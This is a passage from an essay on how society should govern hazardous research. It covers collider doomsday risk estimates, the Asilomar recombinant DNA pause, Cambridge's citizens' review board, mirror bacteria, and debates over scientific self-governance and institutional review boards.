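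Some states do not represent the people at risk. Steel compares these people to an unconscious patient with no relatives to speak for him. Doctors may treat such a patient if waiting would harm him and hardly anyone would object to the treatment. By the same reasoning, researchers may test reflective roof coatings, which keep houses cool, without first setting up a democratic procedure. They should be much more reluctant when they cannot tell whether a fair procedure would approve the work.

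## Very small chances of very large harm: particle colliders

Some of the conditions that bioethicists propose in place of consent make no sense for an experiment that might destroy the Earth. Nobody would be left to compensate, and a warning would not help anyone escape. The main condition that still applies is the ceiling on risk. Physicists have argued about that ceiling in unusual detail because of particle colliders, which smash fast-moving particles together to find out what matter is made of. Colliders are also an unusually pure case of scientific inquiry, because their main purpose is knowledge and they involve no weapon, product or human subjects.

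### Strangelets and black holes

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory collides gold nuclei. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Some physicists have speculated that "strange matter", which also contains strange quarks, might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it, called a strangelet, would attract ordinary nuclei if it were negatively charged. It might convert them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet.

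In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from Walter Wagner about black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Wilczek called a disaster involving strangelets, small lumps of strange matter, "not plausible", but his comments still set off a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven's director then asked a panel of four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists what a disaster would require. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough to do damage, collisions would have to be able to make them, and their most stable form would have to be negatively charged. The panel thought each of these unlikely.

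Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, might create a dangerous black hole. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make one. But if space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at very short distances, and colliding protons might then form a microscopic black hole. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed that radiation directly. A black hole that didn't evaporate might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow the planet.

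### The reply from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have been colliding with the Earth at higher energies than the LHC's for billions of years. CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that nature has already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC research programmes on Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe, yet the Earth and the stars still exist.

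This comparison is incomplete because two beams that collide head-on can produce something that moves slowly. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving fast. A fast strangelet might break up in the Moon's rock before doing any harm, and a fast, uncharged black hole might pass straight through the Earth.

To close the gap for strangelets, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the products move slowly. New stars would sweep up any dangerous strangelets, which would then make the stars explode. From the observed rate of stellar explosions, they inferred that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth during its planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this bound does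 not hold if a strangelet lives long enough to cause a catastrophe on Earth but decays before it reaches a star.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed for the sake of argument that black holes don't evaporate and can lose their charge. They calculated how fast one would grow, using the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a dense star. This depends on the distance beyond which extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the solar system will come to its natural end before the black hole has grown significantly. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have produced black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, but astronomers observe such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so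 there is no distance at which the Earth would be in danger.

Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ellis and four colleagues went further and wrote of "no conceivable danger". Four of the five worked at CERN. The legal scholar Eric Johnson, in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), objects to the stronger wording. He also thinks the review was misleadingly presented as a continuation of CERN's 2003 report, which had relied on evaporation. The newer argument strengthens the case for safety because it works even if the older one fails. But CERN had declared the collider safe five years before it had the newer argument.

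### Kent's multiplication

A chance of 1 in 50 million sounds negligible. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied it by the number of people who would die, which was then about 6 billion:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths

The Brookhaven panel's weakest bound, which it derived from the Moon's survival on its most cautious assumptions, was about 10⁻⁵. That gives 60,000.

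These figures are upper limits. The astronomical evidence by itself doesn't rule out RHIC killing 120 people on average, but it doesn't show that RHIC would do so. Kent says that if current theory is right, the true risk is exactly zero. But he thinks that when somebody offers a bound as sufficient reassurance, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high. He thinks it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, perhaps through radiation, and guesses that most people would draw the line at around ten deaths or fewer.

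Alvaro de Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent replies that risk analysts normally treat a small chance of a huge loss as at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected amount, and that people buy insurance for the same reason. Small probabilities are also easy to misjudge. Dar and colleagues, including de Rújula, wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to 1 in 50 million. If every run independently carried that maximum risk, the chance that one of them would destroy the Earth would be about 63 per cent.

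The Brookhaven panel made a similar mistake. The first version of its report described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the panel removed the phrase, declined to say what risk would be acceptable, and relied on its theoretical arguments. Kent accepts that this may be defensible. But as he understands it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and he knows of no attempt to seek authorisation again.

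Kent also compares the bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the risk of serious harm to the few most exposed people below 1 in a million per year. If such an event would kill about five people, the equivalent limit for killing everyone is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. This comparison is less convincing than the one with 120 deaths. The British rule protects individuals, and each individual's risk from RHIC, even at the bound, was about 500 times lower than the rule allows. The collider fails only if total deaths matter as well. They should, for the same reason that a review board should care whether a study endangers ten bystanders or a million, but Kent's figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is his own extension of the policy. (He also suggests a limit of 10⁻²² for people who count the loss of future generations.)

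Kent concedes that basic science has value and might one day save many lives. These benefits could justify taking a risk, but they can't make the risk negligible, as the public had heard it was. Others proposed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, around 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent answers that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly justify those deaths by pointing out that many more people die naturally.

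### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Kent had noted in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that physicists usually dismiss a hypothesis with a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that this habit is unsafe when the aim is to exclude a global catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this concern into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

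P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is correct. Suppose a report puts this at 1 in a billion, and such reports have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that if this one does, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) to the risk, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe would kill all 6.5 billion people, expected deaths rise from about 6.5 to about 6,500.

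Better physics in the safety report hardly changes the overall risk estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, in a talk, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. If that is the risk assuming the report's argument is sound, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Serious physics experiments have also gone wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. RHIC's safety case also had a gap. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick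 Bostrom observed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They repaired the argument and bounded the risk at 10⁻¹² per year, but RHIC had by then been running for five years.

The physicists' best reply, made by Jaffe and colleagues, is that several independent arguments would have to be wrong at once. Ord and colleagues agree that having several arguments helps, and praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. With the other figure unchanged, the second term falls to 10⁻¹², or 0.0065 expected deaths.

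The arguments have to be independent, though. If there is even a 1 in a million chance that a shared mistake ruins all three, expected deaths go back up to about 6.5. Kent warns that the astronomical bounds for RHIC rely on theoretical assumptions, so one error in the theory might undermine both kinds of argument. For black holes, the main connection between the arguments is reassuring. Evaporation and loss of charge depend on similar principles, so if those principles are wrong, black holes probably keep their charge. The Earth would then have stopped the ones that cosmic rays made, and it has evidently survived them.

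Ord and colleagues nevertheless thought the LHC needed further analysis. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument. Their view seems too pessimistic, because a mistake in a safety argument doesn't create a danger. The extra dimensions would still have to exist, the collisions would have to produce black holes, and these would have to be stable and grow quickly. Giddings and Mangano also calculated that most of the black holes would escape the Earth's gravity. Still, somebody should have made this case explicitly, with numbers, before the collider started. The years of operation since then make a high risk very unlikely, but they don't show whether the risk was 1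 in a million or zero.

### The lawsuits

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in the United States to stop the LHC. Johnson reports that the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. Zyga (2010) reports in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* that a further ruling found that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm", and that the US government was the wrong party to sue because it didn't control the collider.

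Johnson argues that the usual analysis for granting an injunction fails when the alleged harm is the end of the planet. A judge normally compares the harm of wrongly stopping an activity with the harm of wrongly allowing it. If the alleged harm is the loss of everything, almost any story about how it could happen will be enough to win an injunction. But a judge who refuses to make the comparison may fail to stop an experiment that really is dangerous.

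CERN has immunity from its member states' courts, so a German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, asked German courts to make Germany, a member, press for a limit on the LHC's energy. The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, refused to take up her complaint, but it set a demanding standard in its reasons. The greater the possible harm, the less probable it has to be before the state must act, and the current state of science and technology must "practically exclude" an apocalyptic outcome. If experts discuss a comprehensible way for one to happen, or can't fully exclude it, the state must not take part in the project.

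The complaint failed because she had not shown that there was a danger. Some of her mechanisms were unpublished and not even worked out in outline. The Court held that the size of the alleged harm didn't excuse this, since people could otherwise stop any research by inventing a disaster to fit it. Nor did it matter that nobody had refuted her view by experiment. (A later ruling in North Rhine-Westphalia also relied on CERN's safety reports, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.)

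This is a sensible rule for lawsuits, but it doesn't address Ord and colleagues' problem, because a bystander can't describe a mistake that no expert has found yet. The Court treats doubts beyond present knowledge as a residual risk that all citizens must bear. But people can study how often safety arguments contain mistakes, so the government should take that frequency into account before it approves an experiment. The Court does require the state to use the available sources of knowledge and carry out an expert risk analysis, which could include having people outside the project search for errors.

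### Why the standard cannot be zero

Nobody can prove that an experiment has no chance of causing a disaster, because the proof might contain a mistake. The Court observed that large experiments in basic physics would hardly be possible if surprising effects had to be ruled out completely. The same demand would stop most other activities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is mainly about AI, discusses a version of this objection known as "Pascal's mugging": if tiny probabilities matter, someone can prohibit almost anything by claiming a big enough harm.

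Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out. A collider that might produce a negatively charged strangelet is different, because physicists can describe how the strangelet would consume the Earth, and switching off the collider would prevent it. Given such a mechanism, a researcher can't dismiss a demand for evidence of safety as a demand for certainty.

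Freedom of research can therefore reasonably depend on a high standard of proof of safety, though not an impossible one. When experts can describe how an experiment could destroy the world, its defenders should have several arguments that it won't, and these shouldn't share their main assumptions. People with no stake in the experiment should have checked the arguments for mistakes. The remaining risk, including the risk that the arguments are mistaken, should be low enough that the expected number of deaths would be acceptable in any other experiment. Kent wants society to agree on the acceptable figure in advance, so that nobody can choose it to suit a machine that is already built.

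The LHC probably met most of this standard on black holes, though CERN's own staff did much of the checking. RHIC's published bounds alone did not meet it, so its approval depended on how much confidence the theoretical arguments deserved. Kent thought that more theoretical work, perhaps with a cautious programme of preliminary experiments, could almost certainly have lowered those bounds a great deal. This would have delayed the gold collisions by a few years, but they would have produced the same results.

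## Whether scientists may govern their own hazardous work

Physicists wrote the safety reports on RHIC and the LHC, and they were also the people who most wanted the results. Many scientists see nothing wrong with this, since hardly anyone else understands the work. *The Republic of Science*, by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), is the classic defence of self-governance, in which researchers control research without binding decisions from outside.

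### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi imagines a group of helpers who have to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If they divide the pieces and work separately, few of each helper's pieces will fit together. If each gets a duplicate of the full set, the group will do little better than its best member alone. They are fastest when they work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever one of them fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A supervisor who gave all the orders would limit the group to what he could work out by himself.

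In science, published results take the place of the visible puzzle. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows in advance what scientists will discover, so they can only proceed a step at a time.
2. The best person to choose a step is whoever knows that part of the subject best.
3. No one has a sound understanding of more than a tiny part of science.
4. So a central authority would choose worse steps than scientists who choose for themselves and adjust to one another's results.

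Polanyi compares science to a market, where producers and consumers adjust to one another through prices and nobody plans the outcome. Scientists adjust to one another's publications instead, and professional standards guide their choices. They also have to judge one another's work, although a chemist can't assess most of astronomy. Polanyi argues that each scientist can assess the fields next to his own, and that these areas of competence overlap, so chains of competent judges connect the whole of science.

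Polanyi supports the argument with a failure he had witnessed. In 1945 the body that distributed British university grants asked the Royal Society to help fill gaps in the country's research. Polanyi helped draw up the list of neglected subjects in chemistry, thought it vague and trivial, and later found that the exercise had had almost no effect. This shows that some committees without much power achieved little, but not that central direction would bring science nearly to a standstill, as he claims. He also sets aside industrial and government laboratories, where managers often assign the problems.

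Still, the argument gives a good reason to let scientists decide which problems to work on and how good a piece of work is. The argument depends on scientists publishing what they find and having competent peers who are free to say what they think. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes seriously Polanyi's warnings about economic influence on science, but thinks Polanyi's main conclusions need moderating.

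### From merit to safety

In Polanyi's account, scientists judge a contribution by its plausibility, its scientific value (accuracy, importance for the wider system, and interest) and its originality. A plan to make a bird virus spread through the air could do well on all three criteria. None of them concerns danger, and there is no reason they should, since they are meant to measure contributions to knowledge.

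A scientist can learn from a journal article what a laboratory found, but usually not how close it came to infecting the neighbours. Similarly, a factory that pollutes a river can sell its goods cheaply because people downstream bear part of the cost, and buyers can't tell from the price what damage was done.

Suppose better containment would cost a laboratory $200,000 and reduce the chance of an escape from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. An escape would cost the town $1 billion and the laboratory $10 million. The containment would save the town an expected $900,000 and the laboratory $9,000. A laboratory that counted only its own losses wouldn't buy it, even though the total expected savings are more than four times the price.

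Peer reviewers could correct this if they gave full weight to the town's losses, but the conflict-of-interest argument is that they probably won't, because they share the interests of the people they review. A virologist who demands expensive containment for a colleague's experiment is also setting a standard for her own next one. A witness in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) thought that scientists could "hardly trust ourselves to be altruistic" about their own work, and wanted people other than animal virologists and molecular geneticists on review committees. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, the work of a radical scientists' group, listed what researchers stood to gain from rapid progress, including publications, appointments and esteem, none of which go to people living near a laboratory.

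A conflict of interest is a reason to have someone else check the reviewers' verdict, if anyone else can, though it doesn't show that the verdict is wrong. Defenders of self-governance reply that outsiders lack the expertise and that politicians will misuse any control they get. Philip Handler, president of the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1970s, wrote that experiments are inseparable from free inquiry and that some advocates of regulation wanted to use government power to suppress ideas. Defenders can also point out that scientists have voluntarily stopped dangerous work.

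### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, who had earlier dropped his own SV40 experiment, asked scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed much of the method, also signed the appeal, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The biologist Roy Curtiss pledged to stop experiments he had already begun. The pause lasted about seven months, until the February 1975 meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

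This is good evidence that scientists sometimes put other people's safety before their own projects, but weaker evidence that outsiders can count on them to do so. Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) describes a less successful arrangement from the same period. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had hybrid viruses that other laboratories wanted. He worried that the viruses might be unsafe, so the NIH agreed to share such viruses only with researchers who signed a memorandum of understanding. Some researchers signed it and then did not comply.

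About 150 scientists came to Asilomar, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg chose them, and nearly all were leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists could attend if they filed no stories until the meeting ended. The organisers' summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), gives the meeting's purpose as reviewing scientific progress and discussing how to deal with the potential biohazards. The meeting therefore did not address whether anyone should use the technique for weapons or to alter human beings. It also gave the public no part in the decision. Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation, but the participants never formally discussed it.

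The invited scientists also knew less than some other people about what might happen if joined DNA escaped, though they knew more than anyone about how to join it. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the later controversy, writes that many molecular biologists had received only rudimentary training in handling pathogens or in the ecology of microbes. When a British specialist in intestinal infections asked which members of one Asilomar panel had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. A French participant noticed there were no ecologists with a global point of view.

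Some disagreements were moral rather than scientific. At a 1973 meeting on cancer viruses, Francis Black of Yale University said that the deaths of five or ten people might be a small loss compared with the lives that research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, answered that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work and no share in the fame. Both men were experts, but scientific expertise could not settle whether such deaths were acceptable. Watson's reply shows that scientists can speak up for bystanders, although two years later at Asilomar he called for an end to the pause.

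The Asilomar meeting agreed that work could resume only with safeguards and that some experiments should not yet go ahead. These rules were stricter than we would expect if the scientists had acted only from self-interest, which counts in favour of self-governance. But the participants also feared that others would step in. On the last evening, lawyers told them about liability and about federal officials who might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened their resolve to show the world that they could finish what they had begun. Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

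The rules also needed the government to make them binding. The day after the meeting, an NIH committee adopted them as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. They were a condition of funding, so a company that paid for its own research could ignore them. The pause that influenza researchers began in 2012 and the voluntary safety commitments of AI companies raise the same question of what happens when someone breaks a promise.

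The NIH issued fuller guidelines in June 1976. A conference at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous epidemic germ. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber 1977) reported that an overflow crowd attended an NIH meeting that December on relaxing the rules. The first substantial relaxation came at the end of 1978. Scientists wanted it, and evidence supported it. None of the feared hazards had appeared by the time Fredrickson wrote, and he rightly refuses to blame people who couldn't have known this in 1975. But because the hazards didn't appear, the episode never tested whether the scientists would have tightened their rules if the evidence had shown greater danger.

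### The citizens' board in Cambridge

Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars who study science have long criticised Asilomar as insular self-regulation. People in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried something different in 1976, after Harvard University planned a recombinant DNA laboratory. The NIH graded laboratories from P1, the least contained, to P4. Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory in a crowded city, and some of its biologists objected.

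The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025). He took up the DNA issue after a newspaper article about it reached his desk. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, though Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council also asked for a review board.

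The city manager, James Sullivan, explained his choice of board members in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of expert scientists because it would be hard to find any who hadn't already made up their minds, and because people had raised the problem of scientists with "a self interest in experimentation" controlling it. He appointed residents, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. The board could hire scientific consultants and request reports from the universities. Scheffler notes that it also included Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist sympathetic to Science for the People, so it wasn't entirely free of prior views.

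The board reported in January 1977 that decisions about the risks and benefits should not rest with "the inner circles of the scientific establishment", but it recommended letting P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra conditions. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council made the recommendations law the next month. The ordinance banned P4 work and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own biohazard committees. The National Library of Medicine adds that the city required safety training for workers and representatives of laboratory technicians on the universities' committees.

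The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board. The board had studied the subject for about five months, and its verdict should reassure people who fear ignorant outsiders. Outsiders also knew things that molecular biologists had no special reason to know. When the biotechnology company Biogen applied to work in Cambridge in 1980, a reconvened board learned that wooden sewers more than 100 years old served many nearby buildings and often leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before putting it into the sewer.

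The rules did hinder some research. David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that the city forbade work that the NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to look for bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, fearing delay, did some gene cloning at Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory, so at least some of the work moved outside the city's oversight.

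Research in Greater Boston survived local control. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and about 90 of its communities had their own rules by 2024. Scheffler argues that companies came to value stable rules because such rules made a sudden public backlash less likely. Companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules may be only part of the reason the cluster formed there.

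Public oversight can fail too. In 1978 Cambridge accidentally repealed its own ordinance, and by 1979 its committee was running out of members. A city also has a conflict of interest when it hopes to collect taxes from a laboratory. In 1982 Vellucci, whose interests had changed, privately told the head of another company, the Genetics Institute, that he wanted its jobs and taxes but would "roast" him at the public hearing.

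### Mirror life

More recently, scientists have called for restraint over mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, and living things use mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

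In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed they would be safe. They thought it would probably be at least a decade before anyone could make one. One of the scientists, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had worked towards a mirror cell and given it up. The group asked funders not to support efforts to create mirror organisms, but did not want to stop work on individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as long-lasting drugs.

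This is self-governance at its best. Scientists with relevant expertise gave the warning early, and some of them were arguing against their own projects. A city council, or even a national regulator, would have struggled to identify the danger first. The scientists also published their reasons so that others could look for mistakes, much as Polanyi would have wanted.

The restraint also required relatively little sacrifice, because nobody had a mirror bacterium or a factory that depended on one. The choice gets harder as useful work approaches the dangerous step. For example, a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, could help to produce mirror drugs in quantity, but it would also bring researchers much closer to a mirror cell. Scientists discussed where to draw the line at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025. A chemist who has spent ten years on such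 a ribosome may have valuable advice about where the line should go, but she also has a strong personal stake in the decision.

Voluntary restraint also has to work almost everywhere. Suppose 50 laboratories eventually become able to make a mirror bacterium, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of doing so despite the warning. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The scientists' appeal to funders could reduce that chance, but a privately financed laboratory could ignore the appeal, and only a law in force where that laboratory operates could bind it.

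### Kitcher's well-ordered science

Polanyi's ideal society offers "no part to the popular will" in the pursuit of excellence. Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* gives the main rival account. He calls science well-ordered if its course matches what representatives of society would choose after an ideal discussion. In that discussion, the representatives start with their own preferences and revise them into "tutored preferences" after hearing one another's needs and experts' explanations of what different lines of research might achieve. They then use experts' estimates of the chances of success to decide how to divide resources among the lines of research. They also decide which methods are morally acceptable, and scientists look for the most efficient way to proceed within those limits.

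Polanyi would object that nobody can make the estimates. In January 1945, a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell couldn't think of any technical use for relativity on a BBC programme. A committee asked to choose useful research in 1905 would hardly have picked Einstein's. This is a serious objection to letting anyone, including the public, plan discoveries.

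Polanyi's argument has less force against public limits on dangerous methods. An engineer can assess a laboratory's air filters without knowing what scientists will learn from the virus inside. Even when the danger is uncertain, the people who might catch the virus have at least as much right as the virologist to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Polanyi's argument and Kitcher's can therefore both be largely right if scientists choose which questions to pursue and the public decides which risks they may take to answer them.

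A more worrying objection is that the public can be ill-informed or intolerant. In 1981 about 200 residents of Somerville, next to Cambridge, met to consider the Genetics Institute's plans for a laboratory there. The company had blamed earlier safety fears on left-wing radicals and selfish politicians, and one of its founders offered to swallow anything it made. The residents were not persuaded, the city seemed ready to ban the research, and the company left. The residents' distrust was understandable, but they probably overestimated the danger. Public power can do much more damage when it is used against ideas. Polanyi recalls that the Soviet Union stopped genetics research for twenty-five years.

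Kitcher rejects what he calls "vulgar democracy", in which people's untutored wishes decide what scientists study, because it would lead to a tyranny of the ignorant. But the representatives whose discussion he would rely on instead are imaginary. If a real city votes against an experiment that an ideal discussion would have approved, somebody still has to decide whether to follow the vote. Scientists who say that the public would agree with them if it understood the facts may be right, but they also have an interest in believing it.

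In *The Rightful Place of Science* (2021), the philosopher Heather Douglas observes that scientists who worry about democratising science fear that people will end up voting on results. She thinks experts should keep in touch with the public's needs, and that decisions binding on society should remain democratically accountable. The public can sensibly vote on whether to allow a P4 laboratory in a crowded city, even though a vote on whether genes consist of DNA would be absurd.

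The Cambridge board came fairly close to Kitcher's ideal on this narrower question. Its members had time to learn, heard from experts who disagreed, and had to consider effects on public health. They treated the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering as outside their task, which made it harder for anyone to stop the work merely because they disliked it. The main weakness of local control was that an epidemic would spread beyond the city. Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, had said that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world". He was trying to calm local fears, but his remark was also a good reason for national and international rules.

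A board with power over research should also have to give reasons for its decisions, as German law requires of anyone who restricts an experiment. In the 1980s the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a Cambridge ban on certain toxic chemicals and ruled that local health authorities did not have to state the reasons for their regulations. Without stated reasons, scientists can't challenge a board's evidence, and neighbours can't see whether it has taken their safety seriously.

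## Whether review before research is censorship

Cambridge improvised its citizens' board to deal with one university's plans, but institutional review boards are a permanent part of American research on people. In *The New Censorship* (2004), the law professor Philip Hamburger argues that requiring a board's approval before research amounts to licensing speech, which the US Constitution forbids. The boards mainly protect research subjects, but his argument is also relevant to protecting bystanders, because a permit system for hazardous experiments would also require scientists to get approval first.

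### How a review board works

According to the AAUP, the main American association of professors, an institutional review board must have at least five members, including one who works mainly in a science, one who works mainly in a nonscientific discipline, and one who has no other connection with the institution. The law professor David Hyman notes in *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* (2007) that the board must weigh risks against benefits and decide whether the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects and chosen the subjects fairly.

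A researcher submits a plan, a consent form and, for a survey or interview, often the exact questions to a review board. The board can approve or reject the study, but it usually demands changes, such as rewording a question, leaving out people's names or destroying recordings after use. It can also halt a study that breaks its conditions. Some low-risk work gets a quicker review and some is exempt, but federal officials have recommended that someone other than the researcher decide what is exempt.

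Bledsoe, Sherin and colleagues write in *Regulating creativity* (2007) that legislators gave the work of reviewing research to local institutions to avoid creating a central bureaucracy. Riley (2013) thinks this choice let academic medicine keep considerable autonomy. Review boards are therefore partly a form of self-governance, since colleagues judge colleagues, but they do so under federal rules.

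The government spreads those rules mainly through funding. A university that wants federal support for research on people must promise that a board will review the work. The AAUP notes that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, applies its own version regardless of funding. For years officials also pressed universities to extend the promise to research that the government did not fund. In the late 1990s just under 500 institutions had a standing agreement that covered many projects, and Hamburger reports that only about half a dozen had declined to extend it to all their research on people. The pressure eased after 2000, but universities also feared lawsuits. If an unreviewed study injured someone, the victim's lawyer could argue that the university had skipped the standard precaution.

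The University of Chicago was one of the few universities that declined to promise to review research without federal funding, but it reviewed such research anyway. Hyman reports that nearly 80 per cent of the projects before its social science board were privately funded, paid for by the researchers themselves or unfunded. A condition on federal grants had thus helped to extend review to researchers who had no federal grant.

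### Hamburger's argument

Hamburger's case has six steps:

1. The First Amendment forbids laws that make people get permission before they speak or print.
2. The federal rules make researchers get permission before they begin.
3. The rules aim at speech and printing, because of how they define research.
4. The government cannot escape the First Amendment by attaching the requirement to its grants, or by letting the fear of lawsuits enforce it.
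5. The injuries that research causes do not justify an exception.
6. The requirement seriously harms researchers and costs society knowledge.

The first step relies on English history. In the seventeenth century, printers needed a licence for each book, and the licensors included bishops and university officials. They granted most licences, sometimes after striking out passages. England gave up the system in 1695, and Hamburger thinks the First Amendment was meant above all to prevent its return. Licensing requires people to get an official's permission before they publish, whereas libel law punishes them only if they break it. He fears that people who depend on officials for permission will be less willing to hold those officials to account.

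The third step in Hamburger's argument is the most controversial. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and Hamburger infers that the rule singles out people who hope to make a general statement. He says the government may require a licence to handle monkeys, but not one that applies only to people who handle monkeys for modern science. Similarly, a journalist and a political scientist may ask the same voter the same question, but only the political scientist needs a board's approval.

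This is a good objection to reviewing questions, but a weaker one to reviewing physical interventions, because there is an innocent reason to treat research differently. A doctor who tries an unusual drug is normally trying to help the patient who takes it. A researcher may give the same drug to learn something that will help other people, so the patient has more reason to want an independent check. The rule mentions knowledge because pursuing it creates this conflict of interest, and a board can worry about the conflict without caring what the study finds.

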